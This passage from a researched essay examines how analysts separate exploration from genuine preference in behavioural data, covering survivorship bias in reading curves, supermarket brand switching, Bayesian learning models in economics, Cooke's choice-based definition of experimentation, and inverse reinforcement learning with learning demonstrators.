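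interest after n books = baseline + A × nᵃ / (nᵃ + bᵃ) × exp(−n / s)

The fraction grows towards 1 as the reader gets into the genre, and the exponential shrinks towards 0 as they tire of it. A sets the size of the effect, and a, b and s set its timing.

Among readers whose ratings showed a peak, the median peak came after about 11 books in a genre. The pooled curve for all readers peaked at about 34. A recommender that relied on the pooled curve would keep offering the genre to the median reader in the first group for about 23 books too long.

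Zhou's explanation is that readers who lose interest early stop reading the genre, so the later part of the pooled curve leaves them out. For example, interest might peak at book 10 for 60 readers and at book 30 for another 40. The first group likes 70 percent of books around book 10 and 40 percent around book 30, while the second group likes 50 percent and then 70 percent. If everyone kept reading, the overall share of books liked would fall from 62 to 52 percent. But if only six of the first group are still reading at book 30, the share rises from 62 to 66 percent, even though most of the original 100 readers like the genre less by then.

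Zhou also gives an exact formula for how unusual the remaining readers are:

average peak of those who remain − average peak of everyone = covariance of peak and remaining / share who remain

In the example, interest peaks at an average of 18 books for all 100 readers and 27.4 for the 46 who remain at book 30. The difference of 9.4 is the covariance between when a reader's interest peaks and whether they stay (4.32), divided by the share who stay (0.46). If leaving had nothing to do with when interest peaked, the covariance would be zero and the two averages would be equal.

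Zhou tested this explanation by simulating 1,000 users. When users with early peaks left sooner, the pooled peak came 3.0 times as late as the median individual peak, about the same ratio as on Goodreads. When all users stayed equally long, the two peaks almost coincided. Zhou then compared three real datasets.

| Dataset | Median individual peak | Peak of the pooled curve |
|---|---|---|
| Goodreads (books) | 11.2 | 34.2 |
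| Amazon Electronics (purchases) | 10.4 | 55.2 |
| MovieLens (films) | 9.0 | 8.4 |

MovieLens users often rate films they saw in the past, so the number they rate should depend less on whether their interest is still growing. Zhou found little distortion in the MovieLens data, as expected.

The Goodreads result is less clear than it looks in the table. The pooled curve drops by only 7.5 percent after its peak, so the exact position of that peak means little. Zhou's theorem predicts that the pooled peak will come later than the individual one, but of the seven genres with a pooled curve, only romance fit that pattern. The two peaks were about equal for mysteries, and in the other five genres the pooled peak came clearly earlier. For fantasy, it came at 4.7 books, while the median individual peak came at 10.9. Something else must be affecting most genres. Readers may, for instance, begin with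 a genre's most famous books and then move on to weaker ones.

### The risk of labeling individual users as curious

If averages mislead, analysts can fit a curve to each user instead. Zhou used *synthetic null calibration* to test how well this works. In this method, the analyst creates artificial users without the pattern being tested for, gives their data as much random noise as the real data, and runs it through the same software. The analyst then counts how often the software still finds the pattern to learn how many of its findings in the real data to distrust.

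Zhou's original classifier labeled 35.5 percent of real Goodreads users as having interest that rose and then fell. It gave the same label to 32 percent of artificial users whose interest only declined, and to 44 percent of those whose interest never changed. With just 15 to 75 ratings per person, a flexible curve can easily fit a peak to random noise.

A stricter classifier labeled 28.2 percent of the real users, 24.0 percent of the artificial users with declining interest, and 35.6 percent of artificial users who really did have a peak. If x is the true share of users with a peak, and all the others have declining interest, then

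0.282 = 0.356x + 0.240 × (1 − x)

which gives an x of about 36 percent. But the answer is extremely sensitive. If the classifier had labeled 25 percent of the real users, x would be 9 percent, and if it had labeled 31 percent, x would be 60 percent. Even if 36 percent is right, fewer than half of the users it labeled really have a peak.

This also casts doubt on the figure of 11 books, because it comes from the users the strict classifier labeled. Zhou argues that the finding is about where peaks fall, not how many people have one. But when the software finds a peak in noise, the peak's position depends only on the noise and the fitting method. That might partly explain why the medians are similar in all three datasets.

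Labeling individual users as curious is difficult for the same reason. Someone who clicked on twelve unfamiliar artists in March and two in April may have satisfied their curiosity, or the drop may be due to chance. Before acting on such labels, a developer could run the labeling software on simulated users who choose at random and check how often it labels them curious.

### Switching brands in the supermarket

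Purchases are better evidence than clicks in one respect, because people have to pay for what they try. Peter Riefer, Bradley Love and colleagues at University College London and the data company dunnhumby used Tesco loyalty card data to study more than 280,000 shoppers over several years. The university's announcement, *New model predicts when people are willing to try new things* (2017), lists the six kinds of product they studied: beer, bread, coffee, toilet paper, detergent and yogurt. Love told Bainbridge, in *When people are willing to try new products*, that the team included only people with at least 50 purchases in a category.

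The researchers counted a purchase as exploration if the shopper switched products, and predicted it only from how many times in a row the shopper had bought the same thing. The longer the run, the less likely people were to switch. In laboratory games with money, people had become more likely to switch after a longer run, as if they grew more curious about the alternatives the longer they ignored them. Only about 10 percent of the shoppers behaved like that.

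The team then sent coupons to thousands of people. Those who had recently switched brands were twice as likely to use a coupon for a new product. Shoppers who explored more in one category also tended to explore more in others. The overall amount of exploration was the same in the first two and a half years as in the last.

In *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time*, Hornsby and Love (2020) propose that people come to prefer what they buy. In their model, each choice moves a person's preferences towards the features of whatever they chose. They simulated a shopper with no initial preference between two kinds of product, such as beers with similar tastes but different branding. A few early chance choices grew into a lasting preference for one kind.

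Experiments also tested the idea on people. In one, participants chose between two political candidates on trivial grounds, such as whether the candidate liked cats or dogs. Afterwards, they were more likely to agree with a political position if their candidate turned out to hold it, whether it was traditionally left-wing or right-wing.

If trying a product changes a person's tastes, their informed preference may depend on what they happened to try first.

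But the supermarket records have other possible explanations, including ordinary learning. People who try a coffee and dislike it will switch again soon, while those who like it will keep buying it, so long runs will consist mostly of products that people like, even if nobody's tastes change. Learning could also explain why shoppers differ from players in some laboratory games. Payouts in those games drift, so players have good reason to recheck options they have neglected. Shoppers have less reason to do so, because a brand of toilet paper probably doesn't change much from month to month.

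Differences between shoppers can produce the same pattern. Suppose equal numbers of two kinds of shopper start buying a coffee. Loyal shoppers have a 10 percent chance of switching at each later purchase, and restless ones have a 50 percent chance. At the first of these purchases, 30 percent of all the shoppers switch. Among those who have repeated the purchase three times, only 16 percent switch at the next one. The rate falls because most of the restless shoppers have already left, even though no individual has become more loyal.

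Love's model is simple enough to fit to each shopper separately, which accounts for permanent differences of this kind but not for changes in a shopper's life. For example, someone who has just moved house may try many products for a month and then settle down. The model also left out prices and locations. Love told Bainbridge that he didn't know why people eventually switch, but suggested that their usual product may be missing from the shelf. The coupon result has a similar weakness, since people who look for bargains may both switch brands and use coupons more. Separating these explanations would require a model of what shoppers believed about each brand before they bought it, like those economists have built for brand trial.

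### Ordering from a new restaurant

People ordering food delivery can choose a familiar restaurant or try a new one. Schulz and colleagues (2019) studied this choice in about 1.6 million Deliveroo orders, treating a customer's first order from a restaurant as exploration. They found that customers seemed to be drawn to restaurants whose quality was more uncertain, and used their experience of similar restaurants when choosing new ones. This looks like directed exploration outside the laboratory.

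It is hard to tell from order records which restaurants are new to a customer. *Context-dependent choice and evaluation in real-world consumer behavior* describes a Deliveroo dataset with 195,333 users and 30,552 restaurants. It covers only February and March 2018, and the average user placed about eight orders. A restaurant that first appears in a customer's records in March may be one they ordered from every week the previous autumn. Customers may also try a new restaurant for reasons other than curiosity, such as a discount, a closed favorite, or a guest's choice.

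Counting every order from a lower-rated restaurant as exploration would be even less reliable. *Context-dependent choice and evaluation in real-world consumer behavior* uses the Deliveroo orders to examine whether the average rating of the available restaurants affects how often people choose the top-rated one. If it does, people could appear more adventurous in one city than in another only because the restaurants available to them have a different average rating.

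### Browsing and searching

Another way to look for exploration is to measure how varied someone's browsing is. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Exploration Preference for E-Commerce Recommendation*, did this with 799 users of Etsy, a marketplace for unusual and handmade goods. They represented each item as a point in a space where similar items are close together, and measured how spread out a user's recent items were:

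dispersion = average squared distance of the recent items from their midpoint

One user who looked at sewing patterns in similar styles had a dispersion of 0.172, while another who moved between kitchen items and notebooks had one of 0.507. On average, users' browsing narrowed before a purchase and widened after it. It also widened briefly when they returned to the site after at least four hours away. Existing models predicted purchases and the next item a user would look at more accurately when changes in dispersion were added.

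Wide browsing may not be exploration. After buying a notebook, a user may look at kitchen items because those are next on their shopping list. Users can also explore with low dispersion, as when someone compares six nearly identical notebooks to learn which is best. This is because dispersion measures differences between the items rather than how much the user knows about them.

Researchers can check such interpretations by asking users about themselves. For *Unpacking the exploration–exploitation tradeoff on Snapchat* (2023), Gomez-Zara, Liu and colleagues surveyed 1,073 American Snapchat users about their interest in exploring new content and in returning to familiar content. They then matched the answers to the users' activity on the app. People with more interest in exploring spent more time on the app and saw more content, but communicated less with others.

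They also watched more content from familiar sources. An analyst who took such viewing as a sign that someone wasn't exploring would have misjudged these users. Perhaps keen explorers watch more of everything, or perhaps they look for new things from people they already follow. The study is observational, and an interest in exploring is a general trait, so we can't tell from the study which views were exploratory.

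Search engines can do somewhat better, at least in controlled conditions. *Is Exploratory Search Different?* (Athukorala, Głowacka and colleagues, 2016) compared two kinds of search. In a lookup search, people want something definite, such as a particular paper. In an exploratory search, they have an open-ended goal, such as learning about a field, and no clear stopping point. The researchers gave 32 computer scientists six search tasks, three of each kind, using an interface much like Google Scholar.

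The best signs of whether people were looking something up or exploring were the length of their first query, how far they scrolled down the results, and how long they took to finish. When a task was clearly one or the other, a classifier distinguished the two with nearly 85 percent accuracy. People showed mixed behavior when comparing topics, which is open-ended but has a clear structure, and when finding a complete set of answers, which has a definite goal but requires several sources.

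The researchers knew which searches were exploratory because they had assigned the tasks. In everyday use, a search engine would record the behavior without the label, and exploratory searches might be less common. Suppose one search in five is exploratory and the classifier is right 85 percent of the time for both kinds. Out of 100 searches, it will correctly flag 17 exploratory ones and wrongly flag 12 lookups, so about 41 percent of the flagged searches will be lookups.

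The choices people make during an exploratory search are also not always exploratory. Someone learning about a field may click on a paper because they already know its author writes well. Exploratory choices can occur in other searches too, as when someone looking up a single fact opens an unfamiliar site to see if it is any good. Still, a system that recognized an open-ended search could be more cautious about treating the clicks in it as signs of lasting taste.

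## How do economists separate trial purchases from taste?

Supermarket records show that a shopper changed brands, but not what the shopper expected of the new one. Economists who study brand choice therefore model what each buyer believed before each purchase and how using the product changed that belief. They can then estimate how much of a first purchase came from liking the product and how much from wanting to find out about it.

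### A model of buyers who learn

Most of this work builds on a model that Tülin Erdem and Michael Keane published in 1996. Ching, Erdem and Keane (2015) set out its basic form in *Empirical Models of Learning Dynamics*. Each brand has a true quality that the shopper doesn't know. The shopper's belief about it starts as a normal distribution with variance v. Each use of the product then gives the shopper an impression:

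impression = true quality + noise

The noise averages zero and has variance e. It reflects the fact that one use rarely settles the matter. A detergent may fail on one wine stain and do well on everything else. The shopper combines the impression with the earlier belief by Bayes' rule, which gives a weighted average:

new estimate = [v / (v + e)] × impression + [e / (v + e)] × old estimate

If v and e are both 1, the first impression counts for half of the new estimate. If e is 9, it counts for a tenth. After n uses, the variance of the shopper's belief has fallen to

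remaining uncertainty = 1 / (1/v + n/e)

The order of the impressions makes no difference, so a bad first wash counts no more than a bad tenth one. But early luck matters a lot. Two shoppers who start with the same tastes and beliefs can end up loyal to different brands because one of them had a bad first box.

When choosing between a familiar brand and a new one, the shopper buys the new one if

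expected utility of the new brand − expected utility of the old brand + gain from trial > 0

The gain from trying a new brand is the information value of the purchase, which includes the chance of finding a new favorite. Ching and colleagues point out in their survey that a trial can also be useful when the new brand turns out to be worse, because the shopper then knows how large a discount would make it worth buying.

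The gain from trying something is smaller when the experience is noisy. In the restaurant example, one visit revealed everything, and the information was worth 0.267 at each later dinner. If the visit had given only a noisy impression, with a noise variance of 1, the information would have been worth 0.157 at the next dinner.

To calculate the gain, economists work backwards from a final purchase, when the shopper has no further use for information and buys the brand with the highest expected utility. They then work out the purchase before it, and so on back to the first. They have to do this for every belief the shopper might hold. With seven brands, a belief consists of seven means and seven variances, and even ten values for each would give 100 trillion combinations. Erdem and Keane solved the problem for a random sample of beliefs and interpolated the rest.

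### How caution can hide exploration

An unfamiliar brand offers information, but it is also a risk. In the 2015 version of the model, a cautious shopper treats a brand as if its quality were

estimate − (r / 2) × (remaining uncertainty + e)

where r measures how much the shopper dislikes risk. If e is the same for every brand, caution lowers the new brand relative to the old one by r/2 times the remaining uncertainty. With an r of 0.5 and an uncertainty of 1, that is 0.25.

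The gain from trial and this penalty are both largest for the brands people know least about, and they work in opposite directions. The table shows four imaginary shoppers deciding whether to buy a new brand at the same price as their old one. It adds the amounts together, which simplifies the model.

| Shopper | Expected quality, new minus old | Caution | Gain from trial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
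| Ignores both risk and the future | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dislikes risk but wants to learn | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |
| Expects the new brand to be better but dislikes risk | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Expects the new brand to be worse but wants to learn | −0.25 | 0 | +0.25 | 0 |

All four will buy the new brand half the time, so nobody could tell them apart by counting purchases. Ching and colleagues stress that an analyst can't measure either force from raw data without assuming a model.

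Economists expect a lot of brand switching in markets where the gain from trial outweighs caution, and a lot of loyalty where it doesn't. When caution keeps shoppers loyal, their loyalty is poor evidence of liking, because they may stay with a brand while expecting a rival to be better. People in the card experiments similarly returned to the table they knew when both tables were very uncertain.

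The gain from trying a product disappears at the last purchase, but the dislike of risk remains. An experimenter could separate the two by changing how many purchases remain, but an analyst who has only supermarket records can't.

### Comparing new buyers with experienced ones

Economists compare buyers who know different amounts about the brands. Someone who has used every brand many times has almost nothing left to learn, so the gain from trial and the penalty for uncertainty are both close to zero. That buyer's choices depend on quality, price and passing whims, so economists can use them to estimate how much better one brand is than another and how much buyers care about price.

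The analyst can then compare newer buyers with experienced ones. Suppose 60 percent of experienced buyers choose brand A over brand B, but only 45 percent of newcomers do. On the Bradley-Terry scale, A leads by 0.41 among experienced buyers and trails by 0.20 among newcomers. If the two groups have the same tastes, the gap of 0.61 comes from what newcomers don't yet know. They may expect too little of A, be cautious about it, or want to try B.

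The speed at which the gap closes helps separate these explanations. If one purchase changes people's behavior a lot, they must have started out very unsure and learned a lot from the experience. If behavior changes slowly, either they were fairly sure to begin with or they learned little from each use.

The remaining question is whether buyers think ahead. A *forward-looking* buyer considers the gain from trial, whereas a *myopic* buyer chooses whatever seems best today. Myopic buyers still learn from what they buy, but they never buy something in order to learn. Economists express the difference with a discount factor, the weight a buyer gives to next week's enjoyment relative to this week's. It is 0 for a myopic buyer.

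To estimate how much buyers consider the future, economists need something that affects the future but not today's enjoyment. In Erdem and Keane's model, this includes how much a brand's price varies and how often it advertises. A myopic buyer considers today's price and what they already know, while a forward-looking buyer also considers how likely a bargain or a new advertisement is next month.

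This strategy has weaknesses. Experienced buyers may have different tastes from newcomers. Few people try every brand, because the gain from further trials shrinks as they learn, and some never find the brand they would like best. Those who do try every brand may be unusually adventurous.

Records also tend to start after people have found brands they like, so it is easy to overestimate how much past purchases affect later ones. Erdem and Keane had three years of data and used the first two only to estimate what each household already knew.

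More data would not remove the need for assumptions. The econometrician Gary Chamberlain showed in 1984 that, for choices like these, some complicated enough pattern of hidden differences between people can always explain the data without any effect of past purchases. A buyer who tries a brand once and then stays with it may have discovered that they like it or liked it all along. Ching and colleagues conclude that an analyst can infer something about learning from the data only after restricting both how people differ and how they learn.

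### Do buyers think ahead?

Erdem and Keane fitted their model to 51 weeks of liquid detergent purchases by 167 households in Sioux Falls, South Dakota. Manufacturers introduced three of the seven brands during the three years of records, so buyers had new brands to learn about. The model predicted choices better than a standard one that summarizes past purchases in a "loyalty" score, which is good evidence that past experience matters roughly as the model describes.

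The evidence that people bought detergent in order to learn was much weaker. Raising the weekly discount factor from 0 to 0.995 improved the log-likelihood, a measure of how probable the model makes the observed choices, by only 6 points. The improvement was statistically significant, but averaged over 167 households, it made each household's year of choices less than 4 percent more probable.

Erdem and Keane estimated the weekly discount factor at 1.001 with a standard error of 0.02, which gives a 95 percent interval from about 0.96 to 1.04. Compounded over a year, the lower end means that a person values enjoyment next year at 13 percent of enjoyment now, and the upper end means almost eight times enjoyment now. They gave up estimating the factor and fixed it at 0.995.

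Ching and colleagues don't take this as proof that buyers are myopic, because most people know roughly what to expect from a detergent, and when there is little to learn, a forward-looking buyer acts almost exactly like a myopic one. They suggest studying markets where buyers start out knowing less.

In *A Simple Method to Estimate the Roles of Learning, Inventories and Category*, Ching, Erdem and Keane (2014) studied diaper purchases by 91 households, covering 4,588 household-weeks. To find first-time parents, they picked households that bought no diapers for a long time and then bought them often. The data didn't record births, so some of these families may have had an older child.

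Rather than calculate the gain from trial by working backwards, they estimated it directly from choices with a flexible term:

future value of buying a brand = (a + b × perceived quality) × drop in uncertainty

They estimated a and b separately for each major brand. If both are zero, buyers aren't thinking ahead.

The method depends on an *exclusion restriction*, an assumption that some variable affects one part of a decision but not another. Here the variable is how uncertain the buyer will be about a brand *after* buying it. The buyer's enjoyment of this week's pack depends on their uncertainty now, while lower uncertainty next week helps only with later choices. Using a brand reduces uncertainty only about that brand.

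Suppose a parent's uncertainty about a brand starts at 1 and the noise variance is 4. The first pack lowers the uncertainty to 0.80, the second to 0.67 and the third to 0.57. The drops are 0.20, 0.13 and 0.10, so they shrink faster than the uncertainty. If the amount by which parents favor a brand shrinks in step with these drops, that suggests they value the information.

The drop is calculated rather than measured, using the updating formula and the parent's current uncertainty. The method therefore distinguishes caution from planning by the different shapes of two curves, and it could go wrong if parents don't learn as the formula assumes.

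The researchers also allowed for the possibility that people don't think about diapers every week, which mattered a great deal. The table compares four versions of the model. The last column, calculated from the published estimates, shows how much weight a parent gives the first pack when updating their opinion of a brand.

| Do buyers consider diapers every week? | Do they think ahead? | Log-likelihood | Weight on the first pack |
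|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | −3,601 | 41% |
| Yes | Yes | −3,584 | 10% |
| No | No | −3,563 | 25% |
| No | Yes | −3,521 | 3% |

In a model where buyers consider diapers every week, allowing them to think ahead improves the fit by 17 points but adds eight parameters. That improvement is large enough under one common penalty for extra parameters but not under another. In a model where buyers consider diapers only in some weeks, allowing them to think ahead improves the fit by 43 points, which is large enough under both penalties. Ching and colleagues find this intuitive, since people can't plan a trial in a week when they aren't thinking about the product. They warn against generalizing from diapers to other products.

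In the last column, the weight on the first pack ranges from 41 to 3 percent across the four versions, even though they all describe the same 91 households. An analyst who had stopped at the simplest model would have concluded that parents largely make up their minds after a pack or two, but the best-fitting model implies that they learn very slowly.

Another study of diapers, by Che, Erdem and Öncü (2011), found more strategic trial around the time a growing baby needs the next size up. The theory predicts that parents will experiment then, because they have a new decision to make and many packs still to buy.

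### Other reasons to stay or switch

Learning is only one way past purchases can affect later ones. People also stockpile, form habits, and avoid the trouble of switching products.

Stockpiling is hard to distinguish from learning. In 2003, Erdem, Imai and Keane fitted a model of shoppers who stock up when prices are low. In 2008, Erdem, Keane and Sun fitted a learning model to essentially the same data. The two models fitted about equally well, and both predicted that a price cut raises sales largely by making people buy sooner rather than switch brands.

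Both models even predict that frequent discounts make people less willing to pay full price. In the stockpiling model, this happens because shoppers learn to wait for the next sale, while in a learning model where buyers treat price as a sign of quality, it happens because they come to think less of the brand. A company that wanted to know whether its discounts were damaging its reputation could not find out by checking which model predicted sales better.

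One model could include both causes and estimate the effect of each, but Ching and colleagues wrote in 2013 that this required too much computation, because the model would have to track beliefs, stocks and recent prices for every brand. The diaper study avoided this problem by using its simpler method, with weeks since the last purchase as a proxy for the stock at home.

Matthew Osborne (2011) modeled both learning and switching costs in laundry detergent purchases and found evidence of both. When he ignored learning, he underestimated some measures of how readily buyers switch when prices change by up to 45 percent. But he measured switching costs as buyers' extra tendency to choose whatever they bought last. Ching and colleagues object that this tendency could equally come from habit, from stocks at home, or from giving recent experiences more weight than the standard model allows.

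Researchers have also looked for quick tests that don't require a full model. Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010) reasoned that if learning explains repeat purchases, a person's last purchase should affect their next choice less as they gain experience. They found that it affected experienced buyers just as much in data on margarine and frozen orange juice, and took this as evidence against the learning explanation.

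Ching and colleagues think the test is hard to interpret because a first purchase can make a second more or less likely, depending on whether the buyer's experience was good. If half of a group discover that they like a margarine and half that they don't, the average effect of the first tub may be close to zero although everyone has learned something. The test also assumes that each additional purchase changes the effect by the same amount, when in the learning model the twentieth tub should change almost nothing.

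They raise a similar objection to a test of whether doctors think ahead. Doctors who were going to receive more visits from a new drug's sales representatives were less likely to prescribe it beforehand, as if waiting to learn about it without risking a patient's health. But sales representatives may spend more time on doctors who are hard to persuade.

### Asking buyers what they expect

Much of the difficulty comes from having to guess what people believed. Ching and colleagues recommend asking them, and call the answers *stated preference* data, in contrast to the revealed preferences in purchase records.

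Erdem, Keane, Öncü and Strebel did this in 2005 with people who were deciding between an Apple computer and a Windows PC. The researchers recorded what people bought and also had their ratings of each brand from every period before the purchase. They treated the ratings as noisy measures of what people thought of the brands at the time.

The ratings show how much people learn from each source. If someone's opinion of a brand changes a lot after they read a magazine article but hardly changes after they see an advertisement, they must find the article informative and the advertisement uninformative. Their final purchase would reveal only which brand they chose. People had two reasons to put off buying. Prices were falling, and they could learn more by waiting. According to the fitted model, learning was the more important reason.

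People's stated reasons for switching products can help, as ratings can. Chan, Narasimhan and Xie combined prescription data with patients' own reasons for changing drugs. Some patients had changed because of side effects and others because the drug didn't work. Prescription records alone would not have shown this difference, which matters to a doctor trying to learn which drug suits which patient.

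To separate exploration from liking, it is best to ask people for ratings before they choose. If a shopper rates brand A above brand B and then buys B at the same price, something other than expected enjoyment probably decided the purchase. Asking in advance also avoids the problem Wu found with chatbot comparisons, where people readily explained choices they had never made. Ratings are still imperfect, since people use scales differently and may rate a product highly because it intrigues them.

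### When the analyst knows how each choice turned out

Besides beliefs, purchase records omit the experience that followed each purchase, such as how well the detergent washed. Erdem and Keane dealt with this by simulating many possible sequences of good and bad impressions for each household and averaging over them. This works only if impressions follow the distribution they assumed.

Bunting, Diegert and Maurel (2022), in *Heterogeneity, Uncertainty and Learning*, ask what an analyst can find out when the outcomes are on record. One of their examples is a worker choosing between occupations. The worker's wage depends on characteristics that the analyst can observe, as well as on three things that the analyst can't:

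- ability that the worker already knows about
- ability that the worker has yet to discover
- luck

Their central assumption is that choices can depend on past wages, past jobs and known ability, but not *directly* on undiscovered ability. A worker with a hidden talent for sales can respond only to the wages that talent has earned them so far. The assumption doesn't specify how people form beliefs, so some workers may be overoptimistic and others may look only at last year's pay.

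Under this assumption, the analyst can correct for people leaving jobs that go badly. Suppose 100 people start in sales, and none of them knows anything about their own ability that the analyst doesn't. Fifty have a good first year, and 45 of them stay, earning an average of $60,000 in the second year. The other 50 have a bad first year, and only 10 of them stay, earning an average of $40,000.

The average among those who stayed is about $56,400, which makes sales look better than it is. But among people with the same first-year result, the decision to stay is unrelated to undiscovered ability. The analyst can therefore count each person who stayed after a bad year as five people, and each who stayed after a good year as 1.11. Each group then counts as 50 people, and the average falls to $50,000, which is what all 100 would have earned on average if everyone had stayed.

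This simple weighting fails when workers know things about themselves that the analyst doesn't, because people with the same wages may stay or leave for private reasons. Bunting and colleagues prove that the data can still identify every part of the model if undiscovered ability and luck are normally distributed and some technical conditions hold. They don't need to assume normal distributions when workers have no private knowledge. In both cases, the proof uses 2p + 1 periods of data, where p is the number of separate abilities to discover, so it uses three periods for one ability and five for two.

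In a revision of the paper, Bunting, Diegert and Maurel (2025) apply the method to real occupational choices and find that people learn a substantial amount about their abilities from their wages.

The result recovers what people could have learned and how their choices responded to it, but it doesn't identify which choices were exploratory. An economist would still need a model of decisions to work out how much people valued information. But observing outcomes lets the analyst allow for almost any way of forming beliefs, whereas Erdem and Keane had to assume that shoppers follow Bayes' rule.

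Interaction logs usually lack such outcomes. An employer's records contain the wage the worker saw, but a music service's logs record only that someone played a song, not how much they enjoyed it. A coding assistant's logs come closer if they record whether the code passed its tests, though a programmer may dislike code that passes. Ratings after use would be closer still if most people left them.

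Even good outcome data may not be enough if people learn about their tastes in ways the log doesn't record. Suppose a friend with similar taste recommends a band to a user. The user's next choice then reflects information about their undiscovered taste that didn't come from any recorded experience, so the central assumption fails.

### Choices that would reveal an experiment

All the methods so far need a model of how people learn. *Preference discovery and experimentation* (Cooke, 2017) instead defines experimentation in terms of choices alone. It uses an unusual kind of choice, in which people choose something for today together with the menu they will choose from tomorrow.

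In Cooke's example, Alice can travel to work by bus, which she knows well, or by Uber, which has just arrived in her city. She thinks she will probably prefer the bus. If she is starting a new job tomorrow and will walk there, she takes the bus today. If she will face the same choice again tomorrow, she takes the Uber. Her opinion of the two is the same in both cases, but in the second, what she learns from the Uber ride can help her choose tomorrow.

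Cooke's definition generalizes this reversal. Write (x, M) for having x today and choosing from the menu M tomorrow. A person experiments with b if

(a, {c}) is preferred to (b, {c}) for every single item c

(b, M) is preferred to (a, M) for some menu M

When tomorrow's menu has only one item, information can't improve the choice, so today's choice shows which option the person expects to enjoy more. For Alice, the full pattern might look like this:

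| Tomorrow's menu | What Alice takes today |
|---|---|
| Walking only | Bus |
| Bus only | Bus |
| Uber only | Bus |
| Bus or Uber | Uber |

Economists need to check every one-item menu. If Alice merely liked variety, she might take the Uber today whenever she had to take the bus tomorrow, and the second row would show this. Habit could show up in the same way. Real choices are also noisy, so one set of answers is weak evidence. Someone who tossed a coin for each choice would produce this exact pattern one time in 16.

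Cooke proves that if someone experiments between two options in this way, they must think either could turn out to be better. The reverse doesn't hold. Alice might be unsure about Uber but never try it because she expects the first ride to be too unpleasant.

The same reversals can measure how much someone expects to enjoy an option. Suppose that on a scale from 0 to 1, Alice thinks an Uber ride is equally likely to be worth 0.3 or 0.7 to her, so its expected value is 0.5. She also has an alternative that she knows is worth 0.52. If tomorrow's choice is already fixed, she takes the alternative. If she can choose again tomorrow, trying the Uber gives her an average of 0.02 less today but 0.09 more tomorrow, because half of the time she will learn that the Uber is worth 0.18 more than the alternative.

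If she values both days equally, she reverses her choice this way whenever the known alternative is worth between 0.50 and about 0.57. The bottom of that range is exactly the expected value of the Uber. Cooke proves that this is true in general, as long as trying something reveals its value and the person is unsure of that value. An analyst could use these choices to separate expected enjoyment from information value, but couldn't do so with the restaurant bookings, however many there were.

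Cooke's final theorem goes further and uses people's choices between menus. Suppose Alice takes an Uber today, and tomorrow she can have either another Uber or a known alternative. The value of that menu to her depends on the alternative:

- If the alternative is worth less than 0.3, she will always take the Uber, so the menu is worth 0.5.
- If it is worth more than 0.7, she will never take the Uber, so the menu is worth the same as the alternative.
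- In between, she will take the Uber only if she likes it, so the menu is worth 0.35 plus half the value of the alternative.

On a graph, the line bends at 0.3 and 0.7, the two values Alice considers possible. Its slope between the bends is 0.5, the probability she gives to the lower value. Cooke proves that menus of this kind are enough to recover every taste a person thinks they might have and how likely they think each one is. The analyst also has to include lotteries between options in the menus, to find out whether the person expects to like one thing if they like another. The theorem requires a best and a worst outcome that the person is already sure about.

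The theorem recovers Alice's beliefs about her tastes, not the tastes themselves. To find out whether an Uber is worth 0.3 or 0.7 to her, someone would have to see what she chooses after a ride.

Hardly any existing records contain choices between menus, but the definition of experimentation doesn't require them. Cooke describes a doctor with two depressed patients who have the same symptoms. One will come back regularly, while the other probably won't return. If the doctor gives the returning patient a drug that is less promising than the other patient's but would reveal more about what else might work, the doctor is probably experimenting. Nobody chose the menus in this example, but the patients differed in whether the doctor would get to choose again.

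Like the Horizon Task, Cooke's definition doesn't capture intrinsic curiosity. If someone takes the Uber for the novelty even when tomorrow's journey is settled, an analyst using the definition would conclude that they prefer the Uber.

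## Can an algorithm infer the goals of someone who is still learning?

Computer scientists face a version of the economists' problem in *inverse reinforcement learning*, or IRL, where an algorithm observes how someone behaves and looks for a reward function that would explain it. A reward function gives a number to each action in each situation. In chess, a designer can write one down, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but nobody has a formula for driving courteously or choosing a pleasant route. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application of IRL. Researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travelers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent on their measure of quality.

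### The assumption that people already know

Most IRL methods assume that people know what each option is worth to them and usually choose the best one, with a fixed amount of random error:

P(option) = exp(β × value of that option) / sum of exp(β × value) over all options

The number β measures how reliably someone picks the better option. At 0 they choose at random, and at very high values they almost never make a mistake. Researchers call someone who chooses this way *Boltzmann-rational*. With two options and a β of 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model. An option's value can include later rewards, so the person may plan ahead, but they already know exactly what they like.

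A *learning demonstrator* is a person or agent who is still finding out what serves their goals while an algorithm infers those goals from their behavior. Suppose a listener knows jazz well and has just discovered folk. Their first 10 plays are 8 folk and 2 jazz. They then settle down, and their next 90 plays are 81 jazz and 9 folk. An algorithm that assumes fixed error and a β of 1 will estimate after 10 plays that the listener prefers folk by ln(8/2), or 1.39. After all 100 plays, it will estimate a preference for jazz of 1.59, compared with 2.20 from the last 90 plays alone. Further plays will eventually outweigh the early ones, unless the listener keeps discovering new genres.

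Even a settled expert's behavior usually fits many reward functions. For example, adding 5 points whenever a walker enters a park and subtracting 5 whenever they leave doesn't change the best route, as long as the walk ends outside the park and later points count as much as earlier ones. Rawat and Rust describe several ways to narrow the possibilities, such as observing the same person in two sufficiently different environments or fixing the value of one option in advance. Lee and colleagues did the latter in a 2026 study of serialized fiction, where people may read a weak episode to reach the next one. The researchers set the value of quitting to zero, which let them separate enjoyment of the current episode from the expected value of continuing. These methods still assume that people know what they like.

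### When a robot helps someone who is still learning

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, studied how this assumption affects a robot trying to help a person. A *multi-armed bandit* is a row of slot machines with unknown average payouts. On each turn, the person asks for a machine, but the robot decides which one to play. The person then sees the payout, while the robot sees only the requests.

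The researchers simulated games with four machines and 50 turns, in which each play yielded either 1 point or nothing. They gave the simulated people five ways of learning. For three of the five, a robot that assumed the person already knew the best machine had a worse estimate of the machines' rewards after five requests than before it had seen any.

The next table shows how many points the robot's help added or cost over a whole game.

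| How the simulated person chooses | Robot has the right model of their learning | Robot assumes they already know |
|---|---|---|
| Usually the machine with the best average so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| The same machine after a win, another after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Each machine as often as it seems likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Machines that could plausibly turn out to be good | +2.43 | +1.28 |
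| By a nearly optimal rule | −0.71 | −1.50 |

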